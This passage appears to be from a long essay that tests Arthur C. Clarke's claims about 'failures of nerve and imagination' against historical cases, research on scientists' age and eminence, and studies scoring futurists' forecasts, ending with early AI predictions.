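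Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, comes closer to what Clarke meant by a failure of nerve. In a House of Lords debate in May 1945, Cherwell correctly calculated that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel and could carry only a negligible payload. He let his listeners conclude that such a weapon was impracticable. Clarke grants that this was true in the spring of 1945 but says it had stopped being true by the summer, because an atomic bomb makes even a small payload worth delivering. Cherwell knew about the bomb project, and the public did not. So he, of all Clarke's examples, did have the relevant facts, but his error would not count as a failure of nerve under a rule that considers only published facts. He also could not have mentioned the bomb in an open debate, so we can infer little about his courage from his silence.

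By the time Vannevar Bush testified to the Senate that December, everyone knew about the bomb, though its weight of five tons was still secret. Clarke estimates that carrying it between continents required a rocket of about 200 tons. The German V-2 weighed 14. He calls what followed "the greatest failure of nerve in history", but Bush's testimony fits that description badly. Bush said he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to build such a rocket, which was probably true. He also said it would be "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew a missile over an intercontinental distance in August 1957, less than twelve years later, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as many.

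Bush also advised the senators to leave such rockets out of their thinking, and it was this advice that had consequences. Clarke's own history still partly supports it, because Bush was talking about missiles. The Americans largely abandoned long-range rockets for almost half a decade, until thermonuclear weapons made warheads five times lighter. The Soviets went ahead with the 200-ton rocket, which gave them an early lead in space, but by the time it was ready they no longer needed one that big for war.

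### Comte and Rutherford

Auguste Comte's statement that we could never know the chemistry of the stars is the clearest impossibility claim in the two chapters. The spectroscope already existed when Comte wrote, despite Clarke's remark that nobody could have imagined it. The German optician Joseph von Fraunhofer had built one by 1814, two decades earlier, and had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. In the 1820s the English scientists John Herschel and William Henry Fox Talbot suggested using the colours of a flame's spectrum to identify the substances in the flame.

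By 1835, nobody had established that the dark lines in sunlight match the bright lines of particular elements in the laboratory. Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen did that in 1859, two years after Comte died. Comte's mistake is still a failure of imagination, because the decisive fact was missing. But two of the three pieces were already in print, and a strict judge might call the third an inference that somebody should have drawn sooner, rather than a discovery.

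Ernest Rutherford's case raises a similar difficulty. In September 1933 newspapers reported that he had told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read this in London and soon thought of a way to do it. The neutron, discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, every reaction would set off two more, and the process would keep itself going. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work and failed to find one. German chemists discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938.

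Clarke writes that no scientist could ever have predicted the nuclear reactor or the atomic bomb. But Szilard predicted how both would work five years before the crucial fact about uranium was discovered, and he lacked only the fuel. He foresaw the discovery in outline without being able to make it, which critics of Popper's argument insist is possible. Rutherford's mistake still counts as a failure of imagination, because Szilard's idea was secret and the fact about uranium was unknown.

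Clarke also slightly misidentifies what was missing. He says that Rutherford overlooked the chance of a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. Physicists already had such a reaction. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's own laboratory, split lithium with protons. Each hit released many times the energy of the proton that caused it, but nearly all the protons missed. Rutherford lacked a reaction that sets off further reactions. If his "moonshine" referred only to firing particles at atoms, he was right about that method and made neither of the mistakes Clarke defines. But Clarke says that Rutherford often made fun of people who predicted we would one day harness the atom's energy, which implies that he thought no future method would work.

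### The telephone and the second meaning of "imagination"

Clarke told the story of the telephone and the messenger boys in a 1970 lecture. Wiscombe (2022), in *The Science Behind Science Fiction*, gives that year and the title "The Future Isn't What It Used to Be". The year is consistent with the text of the lecture, in which Clarke says that the satellite Early Bird, launched in 1965, is five years old.

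The story is true in substance, but Clarke changed the wording. Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009) reproduces the exchange from the evidence of 2 May 1879 to the Commons committee on electric lighting. Preece, again the witness, was asked whether the public would largely adopt the telephone and answered, "I think not." He suspected that reports of its use in America were a little exaggerated, and said that Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind". The "No, sir" of Clarke's version does not appear. Preece was then the Post Office's electrician, not yet its chief engineer. Clarke sets the scene correctly in 1970, at the committee on Edison's light, but Clarke (1977), in *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone*, moves it to when news of the telephone first reached England by cable. Others had been telling the story for decades. In the Waipa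 Post (1926), a New Zealand newspaper, the chief engineer advises the government not to adopt the invention.

Preece knew the device well. The IET's *Edison's speaking telegraph* describes his handwritten notes from June 1877 on the mechanics of Edison's version. His answer in 1879 was also reasonable for a while. London's first exchanges opened a few months after he spoke. According to *Troublesome telephony* (Kay, 2015), most subscriptions cost between £15 and £20 a year until 1891. The youngest telegraph boys in London earned 7 shillings a week, or £18 4s a year, which was less than a London subscription, and a boy could also carry parcels. Kay quotes a Leeds solicitor who was giving up his telephone because visiting people in person took less time. In 1889, after the main companies merged, the largest of them had only 23,585 subscribers' lines.

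Other people did expect more. The Spectator of 20 September 1879 wrote that the telephone might have a "fairy-tale future", after a demonstration of Edison's exchange system. In the 1977 address Clarke is kinder to Preece than he had been in 1970. He asks readers whether they would have guessed, a century earlier, that the world would one day have about one telephone for every ten people.

Clarke's 1970 explanation shows what he meant by "imagination." He says that Preece saw the telephone only as a substitute for messenger boys and could not picture how it would change business and social life. Similarly, critics of the first cars said they would be of limited use because there were no roads outside the cities. In a story that Clarke admits may be apocryphal, a committee turned down Gutenberg's printing press because hardly anyone could read. In all three cases the critics described the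 world accurately but assumed the invention would not change it. People built the roads and learned to read partly because cars and books gave them a reason to.

In the 1977 address Clarke adds a superficially similar case. John W. Campbell, the science-fiction editor (not the rocket critic), refused to believe in the early 1940s that anyone could make something as complicated as a television set cheap and reliable enough for the home. Although Clarke credits Campbell with a formidable imagination, this was a failure of nerve. Campbell doubted what engineers could do, and sets were already on sale.

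Clarke's labels fit five of the eight main cases. They do not fit the other three because, as worded, none of those is a claim that something can never be done.

| Case | Clarke's label | Kind of claim | Result under the four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb on flight, about 1903 | Nerve | Impossibility, with known means | Failure of nerve, though the published facts did not yet show how to fly |
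| Bickerton on reaching the Moon, 1926 | Nerve | Impossibility | Failure of nerve, if he meant rockets as well as guns |
| J. W. Campbell on a Moon rocket, 1941 | Nerve | Date, based on a sum that implies impossibility | Neither as worded; the sum alone would be a failure of nerve |
| Bush on long-range missiles, 1945 | Nerve | Date | Neither |
| Preece on electric light, 1879 | Nerve | Impossibility | Failure of nerve, though no durable lamp existed yet |
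| Comte on the chemistry of stars, 1835 | Imagination | Impossibility | Failure of imagination, with part of the answer already in print |
| Rutherford on atomic power, 1930s | Imagination | Impossibility | Failure of imagination, if he meant every method |
| Preece on the telephone, 1879 | Imagination (in 1970) | Use | Neither |

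## Are older and more eminent scientists more often wrong about what is impossible?

In his First Law, Clarke estimated only how likely distinguished, elderly scientists are to be right about what is possible or impossible, so he did not strictly claim that age or fame makes people worse judges. But he would have had no reason to write "distinguished but elderly" unless he thought it made a difference. A fair test would compare older scientists with younger ones, eminent ones with obscure ones, and verdicts of "impossible" with verdicts of "possible".

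Researchers have studied age a good deal and eminence a little. Most of this work bears on the law only indirectly, because it examines how soon scientists accept a new theory, which papers they cite, or what happens to a field when its leader dies, rather than their claims about what is impossible.

### Age and the acceptance of new theories

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and the next generation grows up used to it, not because it persuades them. This claim, now called Planck's principle, is about theories that already exist, while Clarke was writing about what people will be able to do. Still, if Planck was right, we would expect older scientists to be too quick to rule out things that a new theory allows.

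Planck's own experience is weak evidence for his principle. He was thinking of the reception of his early work on the second law of thermodynamics. The sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988 that Planck waited little more than ten years for recognition, which is too short a time for a generation to die out. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

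David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle in 1978 on British scientists' reception of Darwin. They recorded when each scientist accepted evolution after *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. Among the great majority who had accepted it by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The few who had not were almost ten years older on average. Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age* describes an analysis of 78 scientists' written opinions over the same decade, which also found no influence of age.

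In 1980 Diamond studied how age related to scholars' acceptance of cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, which means a correlation weaker than about 0.32. Older scholars were a little less receptive, but age was a poor guide to any particular scholar's opinion.

But in Messeri's own study, senior scientists were at first more likely to accept a new theory. He followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s, when geologists came to believe that the continents move. Those who had adopted the new view by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not, and the gap for 1964 was twenty-three years. It began to shrink in 1966, when new evidence from the sea floor made the theory respectable, and then it reversed. Messeri's explanation is that an unpopular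 idea can damage a career, and senior people can take that risk more safely. Once the idea is safe, the young adopt it faster. Likewise, the chemists who converted to Lavoisier's oxygen theory in the 1770s were middle-aged, and younger chemists converted more readily only after 1785.

This fits poorly with Clarke's account, because an expert's claim that something is impossible matters most while nearly everyone in the field agrees with it, and in Messeri's data the dissenters at that stage were mostly senior. There were so few of them, though, that a handful of unusual careers could have produced much of the early gap.

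Studies of acceptance can also confuse being old with having held an opinion for a long time. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys rejected moving continents until he died in 1989, aged 97, and people often cite him as the typical stubborn old man. But he was in his early thirties when he first argued that the idea was physically impossible. He was right that the forces Alfred Wegener had proposed were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor, but plate tectonics avoids this objection because the ocean floor moves too.

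A more serious limitation is that the theories of Darwin, Lavoisier and the plate tectonicists all won acceptance. In a sample of winning theories, a scientist who accepts every new idea appears to be always right, while one who rejects nine bad ideas and one good one is recorded only as wrong. Such a sample can't show how often older scientists are wrong when they reject an idea.

### Age and the use of new ideas

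Larger studies avoid the problem of picking theories by looking at everything scientists publish. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) traced when new terms appeared in nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and who took them up. They measured age by how long a researcher had been active in the field, according to the American news magazine Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. Papers by researchers early in their careers were more likely to build on new ideas. The papers most likely to do so had a young first author, who in biomedicine usually does the work, and a more experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory. Papers whose first and last authors were both young were less likely to, which suggests that experience does not simply close people's minds.

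*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) used a much larger database of 244 million authors and 241 million articles. Its main results come from a group of 1.1 million people who had published for at least twenty years. The average age of the work these people cited rose from eight to twelve years over a forty-year career. Mathematicians cited the oldest work and computer scientists the newest.

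Cui and colleagues also tried to measure hostility, which is closer to what Clarke had in mind. They used a neural network to classify 236 million citations and counted those that "contrast or compare" as critical. The share of a scientist's papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over thirty years, and the targets were younger than chance would predict. But this count also includes ordinary comparisons, such as putting someone else's result next to a different one in a table. In *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), James Evans, one of the three, says that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". That is a strong reading of such a broad measure.

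In May 2026 the team, with Yiling Lin as an additional author, published a new version in *Science* based on 12.5 million scholars. They found that older scientists were better at connecting work that nobody had connected before, and that younger ones more often wrote "disruptive" papers, which replace older ideas. To measure disruption they sorted later papers into groups. Let i be the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. The index is

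D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

On one citation index, a paper scores close to 1 if later authors cite it but not the work it built on. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of forty years or more, the chance of writing a paper in the top 10% on this index fell sharply with career age in every field.

A month later Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, objected that the index only records a change in citing habits. A paper with three citations can score (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, yet nobody would call it a breakthrough. When they reanalysed the team's data by country, the most disruptive countries were Iraq, where 57.5% of articles had a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56%. China had 26.9%, although its scientists were about equally early in their careers. Perhaps authors in small research systems replace the standard international references with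 local ones, which would raise the score without any new idea. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also calls for rethinking whether the index measures paradigm-shifting creativity.

The *Science* paper also linked the end of compulsory retirement for American professors in 1994 to a shift towards older references. Larrègue and Gingras found that references had been getting older in both the United States and Britain well before 1994, with no visible break afterwards. Their criticisms of the disruption index and the retirement claim are convincing. The simpler finding that people cite older work as they age is less affected, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what a breakthrough looks like. Larrègue and Gingras also question whether citing older work is a fault, and point out that sociologists still cite Marx and Durkheim.

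If age does matter, the cause may be specialising. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who keep entering new fields with those who stay in one. Disruption scores fell with age in both groups, but late-career generalists scored about as high as early-career specialists. This would fit Clarke's remark about the burden of knowledge better than his jokes about senility, though the study measures disruption with the same disputed index.

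Nintil's review essay *Age and science* offers a psychological reason why the First Law might hold. Reasoning ability starts to decline in people's thirties, and older scientists make up for it by recognising patterns from long experience. A proposal unlike anything they have seen therefore strikes them as implausible, while a younger colleague reasons from first principles and sees that it could work. Like the burden of knowledge, this explanation fits Rutherford better than Newcomb or Bickerton, who did reason from first principles but used the wrong ones.

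### Eminence

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied fame separately from age. From 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, they picked out 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They identified 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked, grouping articles by subject matter rather than by citations. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists had not died.

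After a scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so their decline reduced the total by about 2%, and the increase from everyone else raised it by nearly 8%. The American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) reports overall growth of around 7% in the published version of the study. Most of the new papers came from people who had not worked in the subfield before, and the increase was largest among the most highly cited papers.

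Eminence mattered a great deal, since the effect of a death was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. The findings on age count against Clarke's law, because the deaths of older scientists had only a small effect, which Azoulay and colleagues could not measure precisely. A famous scientist of fifty-five seems to discourage newcomers more than one of seventy-five.

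Famous scientists were rarely keeping outsiders away by rejecting their grants or papers, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a funding panel of the National Institutes of Health and only three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stay away because challenging a leading figure seems unlikely to succeed. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions with newer ideas from elsewhere, usually without overturning its accepted views. So the study supports a weaker claim than Clarke's, that eminent people can slow down a field without being wrong about anything in particular.

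### Why a book of famous errors makes the law look true

None of these researchers checked how often scientists were wrong when they said something was impossible. The closest count comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. About 15% of the events they gave no chance of happening did happen, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy, and the experts whom journalists quoted most did slightly worse. These forecasts were about events within a set number of years, which makes them date claims in the terms used here. Even so, the 15% error rate is far lower than Clarke's "very probably wrong" implies.

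Clarke's impression could easily come from how people collect errors. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that experts have called 1,000 proposed inventions impossible, and 900 of them never arrive. The experts were wrong 10% of the time. Few people write about the 900, because there is little to report about an invention that never arrived, such as a perpetual motion machine. An author looking for errors finds only the other 100, so the experts in the resulting book are wrong 100% of the time.

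The same filter makes verdicts of "possible" look better than they are. Suppose experts called another 1,000 proposals possible, and 100 of them were later achieved. The author can praise those 100 correct predictions, while the other 900 never count as errors because the experts set no deadline. The experts in this example have no skill, since a tenth of the proposals are achieved whichever verdict they give. Yet the author would find 100 mistaken verdicts of "impossible", 100 correct verdicts of "possible" and no verdict of "possible" that had clearly failed, which is the pattern the First Law describes.

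Fame also distorts the record. Suppose that eminent scientists make 50 mistaken claims of impossibility and obscure scientists make another 50. Journalists and historians remember 40 of the first group's errors and 5 of the second's. Eminent scientists then account for 89% of the known errors, although both groups made the same number. Eminent people also tend to be older, so a collection like this would appear to show an effect of age as well.

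Even so, the people in Clarke's collection were not all old. Auguste Comte was 37 when he wrote about the stars. William Preece was about 45 when he dismissed Edison's lamp, Vannevar Bush was 55, Rutherford was 62, Simon Newcomb was in his late sixties and Bickerton was 84. All of them count as elderly by Clarke's joking definition except perhaps Comte, because he was a philosopher and the definition hardly covers philosophy.

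A proper test would use a source chosen in advance, such as every issue of one scientific journal over thirty years. The researchers would record every statement that some device or feat was possible or impossible, along with the speaker's age and standing and any qualification such as "with present engines". Judges who did not know who made each statement would then record whether the device or feat had been achieved. Some of the 900 proposals that have not been achieved may still be, so a count made today can only give a minimum for how often "impossible" was wrong. That is a reason to use old statements, and to report separately the ones that rest on a law of physics.

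### Asimov's corollary

In his 1977 exception, the best-known amendment to the law, Isaac Asimov sides with the scientists when they denounce an idea that the public has embraced fervently. The exception covers correct rejections, which a book of errors leaves out, and it makes statistical sense. People adopt some beliefs because they are exciting or comforting, and astrology or a miracle cure can keep a large following for a long time without any evidence. Suppose that 300 of the invented 1,000 rejected proposals have a passionate popular following, and that 6 of those succeed, compared with 94 of the other 700. The scientists are then wrong about 2% of the popular ideas and 13% of the rest. The size and mood of the crowd would therefore help an author judge how far to trust a particular rejection.

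The corollary is hard to apply, though, because Asimov did not explain how much fervour is enough. In January 1956 Richard Woolley, the newly appointed Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge". Magazines and films had by then made millions of people enthusiastic about it, so by the corollary Woolley should have been right, but Sputnik went up less than two years later. Woolley was 49, so the corollary, which is about elderly scientists, may not apply to him. His stated reason was also that nobody would put up enough money, so he was talking less about what rockets could do than about what governments would pay for.

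Asimov's amendment also keeps the part of the law with the least support, which is judging an idea by the age and rank of its opponents. It only adjusts the odds according to who favours the idea. The opponents' reasons would be a better guide.

### Older researchers and AI

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither seniority nor citation counts predicted the answers, though researchers from Asia expected such machines more than forty years sooner than researchers from North America did. If older or more eminent researchers were more inclined to rule things out, one would expect them to give later dates. But the survey asked when such machines would arrive, not whether they were possible, so it tests only predictions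 about dates. Conference authors are also generally young, with few elderly people among them.

Clarke's law doesn't help when eminent older scientists disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who is 78, and Yann LeCun, who is 66, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton thinks machines may soon be more intelligent than people and might take control from them. LeCun has argued for years that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence by themselves, and he dismisses the fear that AI will wipe people out. Bengio, who is 62, shares Hinton's concern about the danger. In 2023, at 75, Hinton said he no longer believed that machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more.

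LeCun thinks that one method will not produce human-level AI and that researchers need another, not that human-level AI is impossible. His claim is like "with present engines, no machine can fly". Applied mechanically, Clarke's law favours Hinton, because he calls something possible and LeCun calls it impossible. But to judge a claim like LeCun's, Clarke would have had to check whether it was true of the engines.

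The result also depends on how one words the dispute. If the claim is that machines could escape human control, Hinton is the one calling it possible. If the claim is that people can build highly intelligent machines and keep them under control, it is LeCun, who is much more confident of this than Hinton. Clarke's law would then make both men almost certainly right, and they could be, because it can be possible both to control a machine and to lose control of it. They disagree about how likely each outcome is and how soon it might come, which the law does not cover.

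## How often forecasters predict too much rather than too little

Hinton and LeCun disagree about how much will happen and how soon, and a forecaster can be wrong in either direction. Clarke thought forecasters imagine too much far less often than they imagine too little. But his examples were experts who had wrongly said something couldn't be done. A better test is to score all of a forecaster's predictions, including the silly ones. Several groups have now done this, and one of them scored Clarke's.

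### Clarke's own score

Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* responds to a common objection to this view, that people are too bad at long-range prediction for it to deserve much weight. In 2022 Karnofsky, who then co-ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score the predictions of three science fiction writers, Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories rather than for being right about the future.

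Arb's staff collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions. A prediction got two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. The graders also rated how hard each prediction had been to make, from 1 for something people already knew to 5 for something no trend pointed to.

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. This matters for Clarke, who said he cared about what would happen, not when. In *Profiles of the Future* he wrote that surgeons would one day operate on patients a world away and every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists. Arb's spreadsheet gives this prediction a target year of 1997 and a score of zero. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in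 Strasbourg, so Clarke was right that it could be done. Such operations are still rare, so he was wrong about how widely hospitals would use them.

In the project's report, Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky's summary of the data keeps only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Of those about what technology would be able to do, Asimov got 48% clearly right, Clarke 43% and Heinlein 35%, if a near miss counts as wrong. All three did worse once predictions about technology's effects on the economy and culture were included:

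| Writer | Right | Wrong | Near miss or ambiguous | Share right, leaving out near misses | Share right, counting near misses as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Of the predictions that graders had rated difficult, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Even so, Karnofsky was less impressed by Clarke than by Asimov, because many of Clarke's correct predictions said that progress would be fairly unexciting. In 1950, for example, Clarke expected that unmanned craft would make the first visits to other planets, without landing.

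Most of Clarke's wrong predictions were overestimates. Of the first 41 predictions in Arb's alphabetical spreadsheet, graders marked 20 right, 6 as near misses and 15 wrong. Thirteen of the 15 were overestimates, such as his prediction that ordinary passengers would fly at twice the speed of sound in 2019. Only one was plainly an underestimate. In 1986 Clarke thought cinemas were unlikely ever to show feature films in the giant-screen IMAX format as it then existed. In the remaining one, about team sports, he expected longer games but smaller squads. All but five of the 41 come from a single book about life in 2019, so they are a narrow sample of his work.

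The 13-to-1 margin is also largely due to how such a list is made. People who write about the future mostly describe things they expect to arrive, and a prediction that something will arrive by a certain date can fail only if it doesn't. The opposite error usually goes unrecorded, because the spreadsheet has no row for an invention Clarke never thought of. Arb's study therefore shows that Clarke, who had a great deal of technical imagination, often predicted too much, but it can't show how often he predicted too little.

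### Why two graders disagree so widely

Karnofsky called the three writers' record "fine", meaning that they were mediocre rather than hopeless, and that people who put more work into forecasting transformative AI should do at least as well. The software engineer Dan Luu disagrees. He graded a set of well-known futurists, and the most accurate one he could score was right about 10% of the time.

Luu's best-known target is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that technology will improve at an accelerating rate. Kurzweil has put his own accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu put it at 7%, counting as correct 4 of the 59 predictions he could grade in a list on Wikipedia. The two men graded different lists, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

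Much of the disagreement between graders comes from how literally they read a prediction. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the last part had come true. A lenient grader would say that small computers were spreading. Luu also leaves out statements that could not be proved wrong, such as that something "may well" happen. He found some of these among the predictions Arb had marked clearly right.

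Luu counts near misses as wrong, while Karnofsky's percentages leave them out, but that choice only moves Clarke from 47% to 40%. Most of the gap between Clarke's 40% and Kurzweil's 7% must come from how strictly their predictions were read and from differences between the two forecasters. Kurzweil made much bolder claims. He predicted, for example, that within ten years of 2001 medicine would be adding more than a year to people's lives every year.

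Luu also found a mistake in Karnofsky's report of a separate study, in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. Karnofsky wrote that 52% of the predictions were false, but 52% was the share of "false" votes among all votes cast. Volunteers had rated as many predictions as they liked, so some predictions counted more than others. When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". Luu is right that the votes should not have been pooled, but his own method is severe, since a prediction needs nearly unanimous votes to average out as "true".

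Even graders using the same scale differ. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the extracted predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those got the same score. The model was generally harsher. Spicer had already adjusted its instructions to bring it closer to Arb, so two graders working independently might agree less often.

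Karnofsky and Luu are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything interesting and true about the world fifty years ahead, and Arb's data suggest that they sometimes can. Luu asks whether to believe a confident forecast as written, and on his evidence the answer is usually no. Neither has a baseline, such as how an ordinary engineer of 1964 would have judged the same predictions, so neither can say whether 40% is good. They do agree that Kurzweil predicted too much, and even Karnofsky, the more lenient of the two, calls him "too aggressive overall".

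### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts independently rated each forecast 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

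That is a demanding standard. If seven judges call a forecast "Okay" and the eighth says "Not Yet", the average is (7 × 2 + 3) / 8 = 2.125, and the forecast fails. With one "Not Yet", a forecast can pass only if at least one other judge finds it remarkable enough for a 1. More than 45% of the forecasts would probably have passed under a simple majority vote.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups by field. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field, including health, defence, aerospace and materials. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, television broadcast from satellites straight to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. Albright attributes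 the success in computing and communication to sustained trends, in which falling costs brought in more people and so drove costs down further.

Everything on the list was supposed to happen, so nearly every failure is an overestimate. As with Arb's data, we can learn little from this about how often people predict too little. The study is more useful as a check on confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but rejects that reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 5/6, or 83%. The hundred innovations on the main list should therefore have been likelier than that, but fewer than half came true.

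### Events that came early, late or never

A study that records when each predicted event took place can catch errors in both directions. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents by governments, the United Nations, research institutes and others. Her team could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the predicted time span, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the technology forecasts, 37% succeeded. Of 32 taken from Kahn and Wiener's book, 12 succeeded, a slightly lower rate than Albright's panel found.

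Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the date of an event. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, reached the same conclusion for technology alone. These findings are weaker evidence against both Clarke and the opposite view than they seem, because one can only measure how early or late an event was if it has happened. The comparison leaves out predicted events that never happen, all of which are cases of predicting too much. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that of 100 predicted events, 40 happen sooner than forecast, 40 happen later and 20 never happen. The average date error could be zero, even though the forecasters predicted too much 60 times and too little 40 times.

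Mullins's team also found a few extreme underestimates. A 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon. The bazooka, which fits that description, had been in use since 1942. Her researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the oldest test of Clarke's remark and may be the fairest. It compared Americans' predictions, including predictions that things would stay as they were, with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. If forecasters usually imagined too little, predictions of no change should have failed more often than predictions of change, but Wise found no significant difference. He also found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than the technology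 itself, and that specialists were no better than anyone else at predictions in their own subject.

Clarke's remark is wrong about people who publish forecasts, because they expect too much at least as often as too little. It could still be true of everyone else, since people who expect nothing new rarely write that down.

### Ultra-intelligent machines by 2001

In his 1970 lecture on life in 2001, Clarke said that either contact with intelligent aliens or the arrival of ultra-intelligent machines would make any discussion of the future meaningless. He said both would happen but nobody knew when, then added that the machines would probably arrive by 2001. In 2001 a computer could beat the world chess champion but could not hold an ordinary conversation.

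One failed "probably" proves little, since events that are 60% likely fail to happen four times in ten. But several other dates in the lecture were also too early. He expected that within ten years homes would have a console for reading any of the world's newspapers, but most people had to wait for the World Wide Web. He thought that within a couple of decades people would dial a meal on a machine that stored a month's food. He also thought that breeders could develop an animal servant, perhaps from the chimpanzee, in time for the housewife of 2001.

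The only general reason he gave for expecting so much was that "the pace of technology is doubling every ten years", which made 2001 as far off as the 1890s. Taken literally, the premise implies far more than that. The 31 years after 1970 would bring 2^3.1 − 1, or about 7.6, times as much progress as all of history before 1970, so almost any forecast would look cautious by comparison.

Neither of Clarke's two failures describes his mistake. Under the four questions, his forecast is a date claim and is classed as "neither", along with most of the errors that Arb, Albright and Luu recorded and probably many overestimates about AI. The scheme needs a third class for overestimates because it leaves so many mistakes without a name.

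Knowing whether a forecast was too high or too low doesn't tell us which premise was false. Clarke's two explanations for underestimates have rough counterparts among overestimates. Comte assumed that what nobody knew would never be known, while Clarke overestimated progress by allowing for no undiscovered difficulties between the computers of 1970 and a machine cleverer than people. Other forecasters predict too much because they ignore known difficulties. Many overestimates have a third cause, which is that the technology works but too few people want it at the price. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until airlines retired it in 2003, and nobody has yet replaced it.

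A single forecast can also err in both directions. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The death rate fell, so Ehrlich overestimated the deaths. But his claim that nothing could prevent them was a failure of nerve, because farmers in India and Pakistan were already harvesting the new high-yield wheat.

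## Famous verdicts on what AI could and could not do

The best-known early forecasts about AI were too optimistic, and nearly all of them included a date. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the field's founders, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, forty years after the talk.

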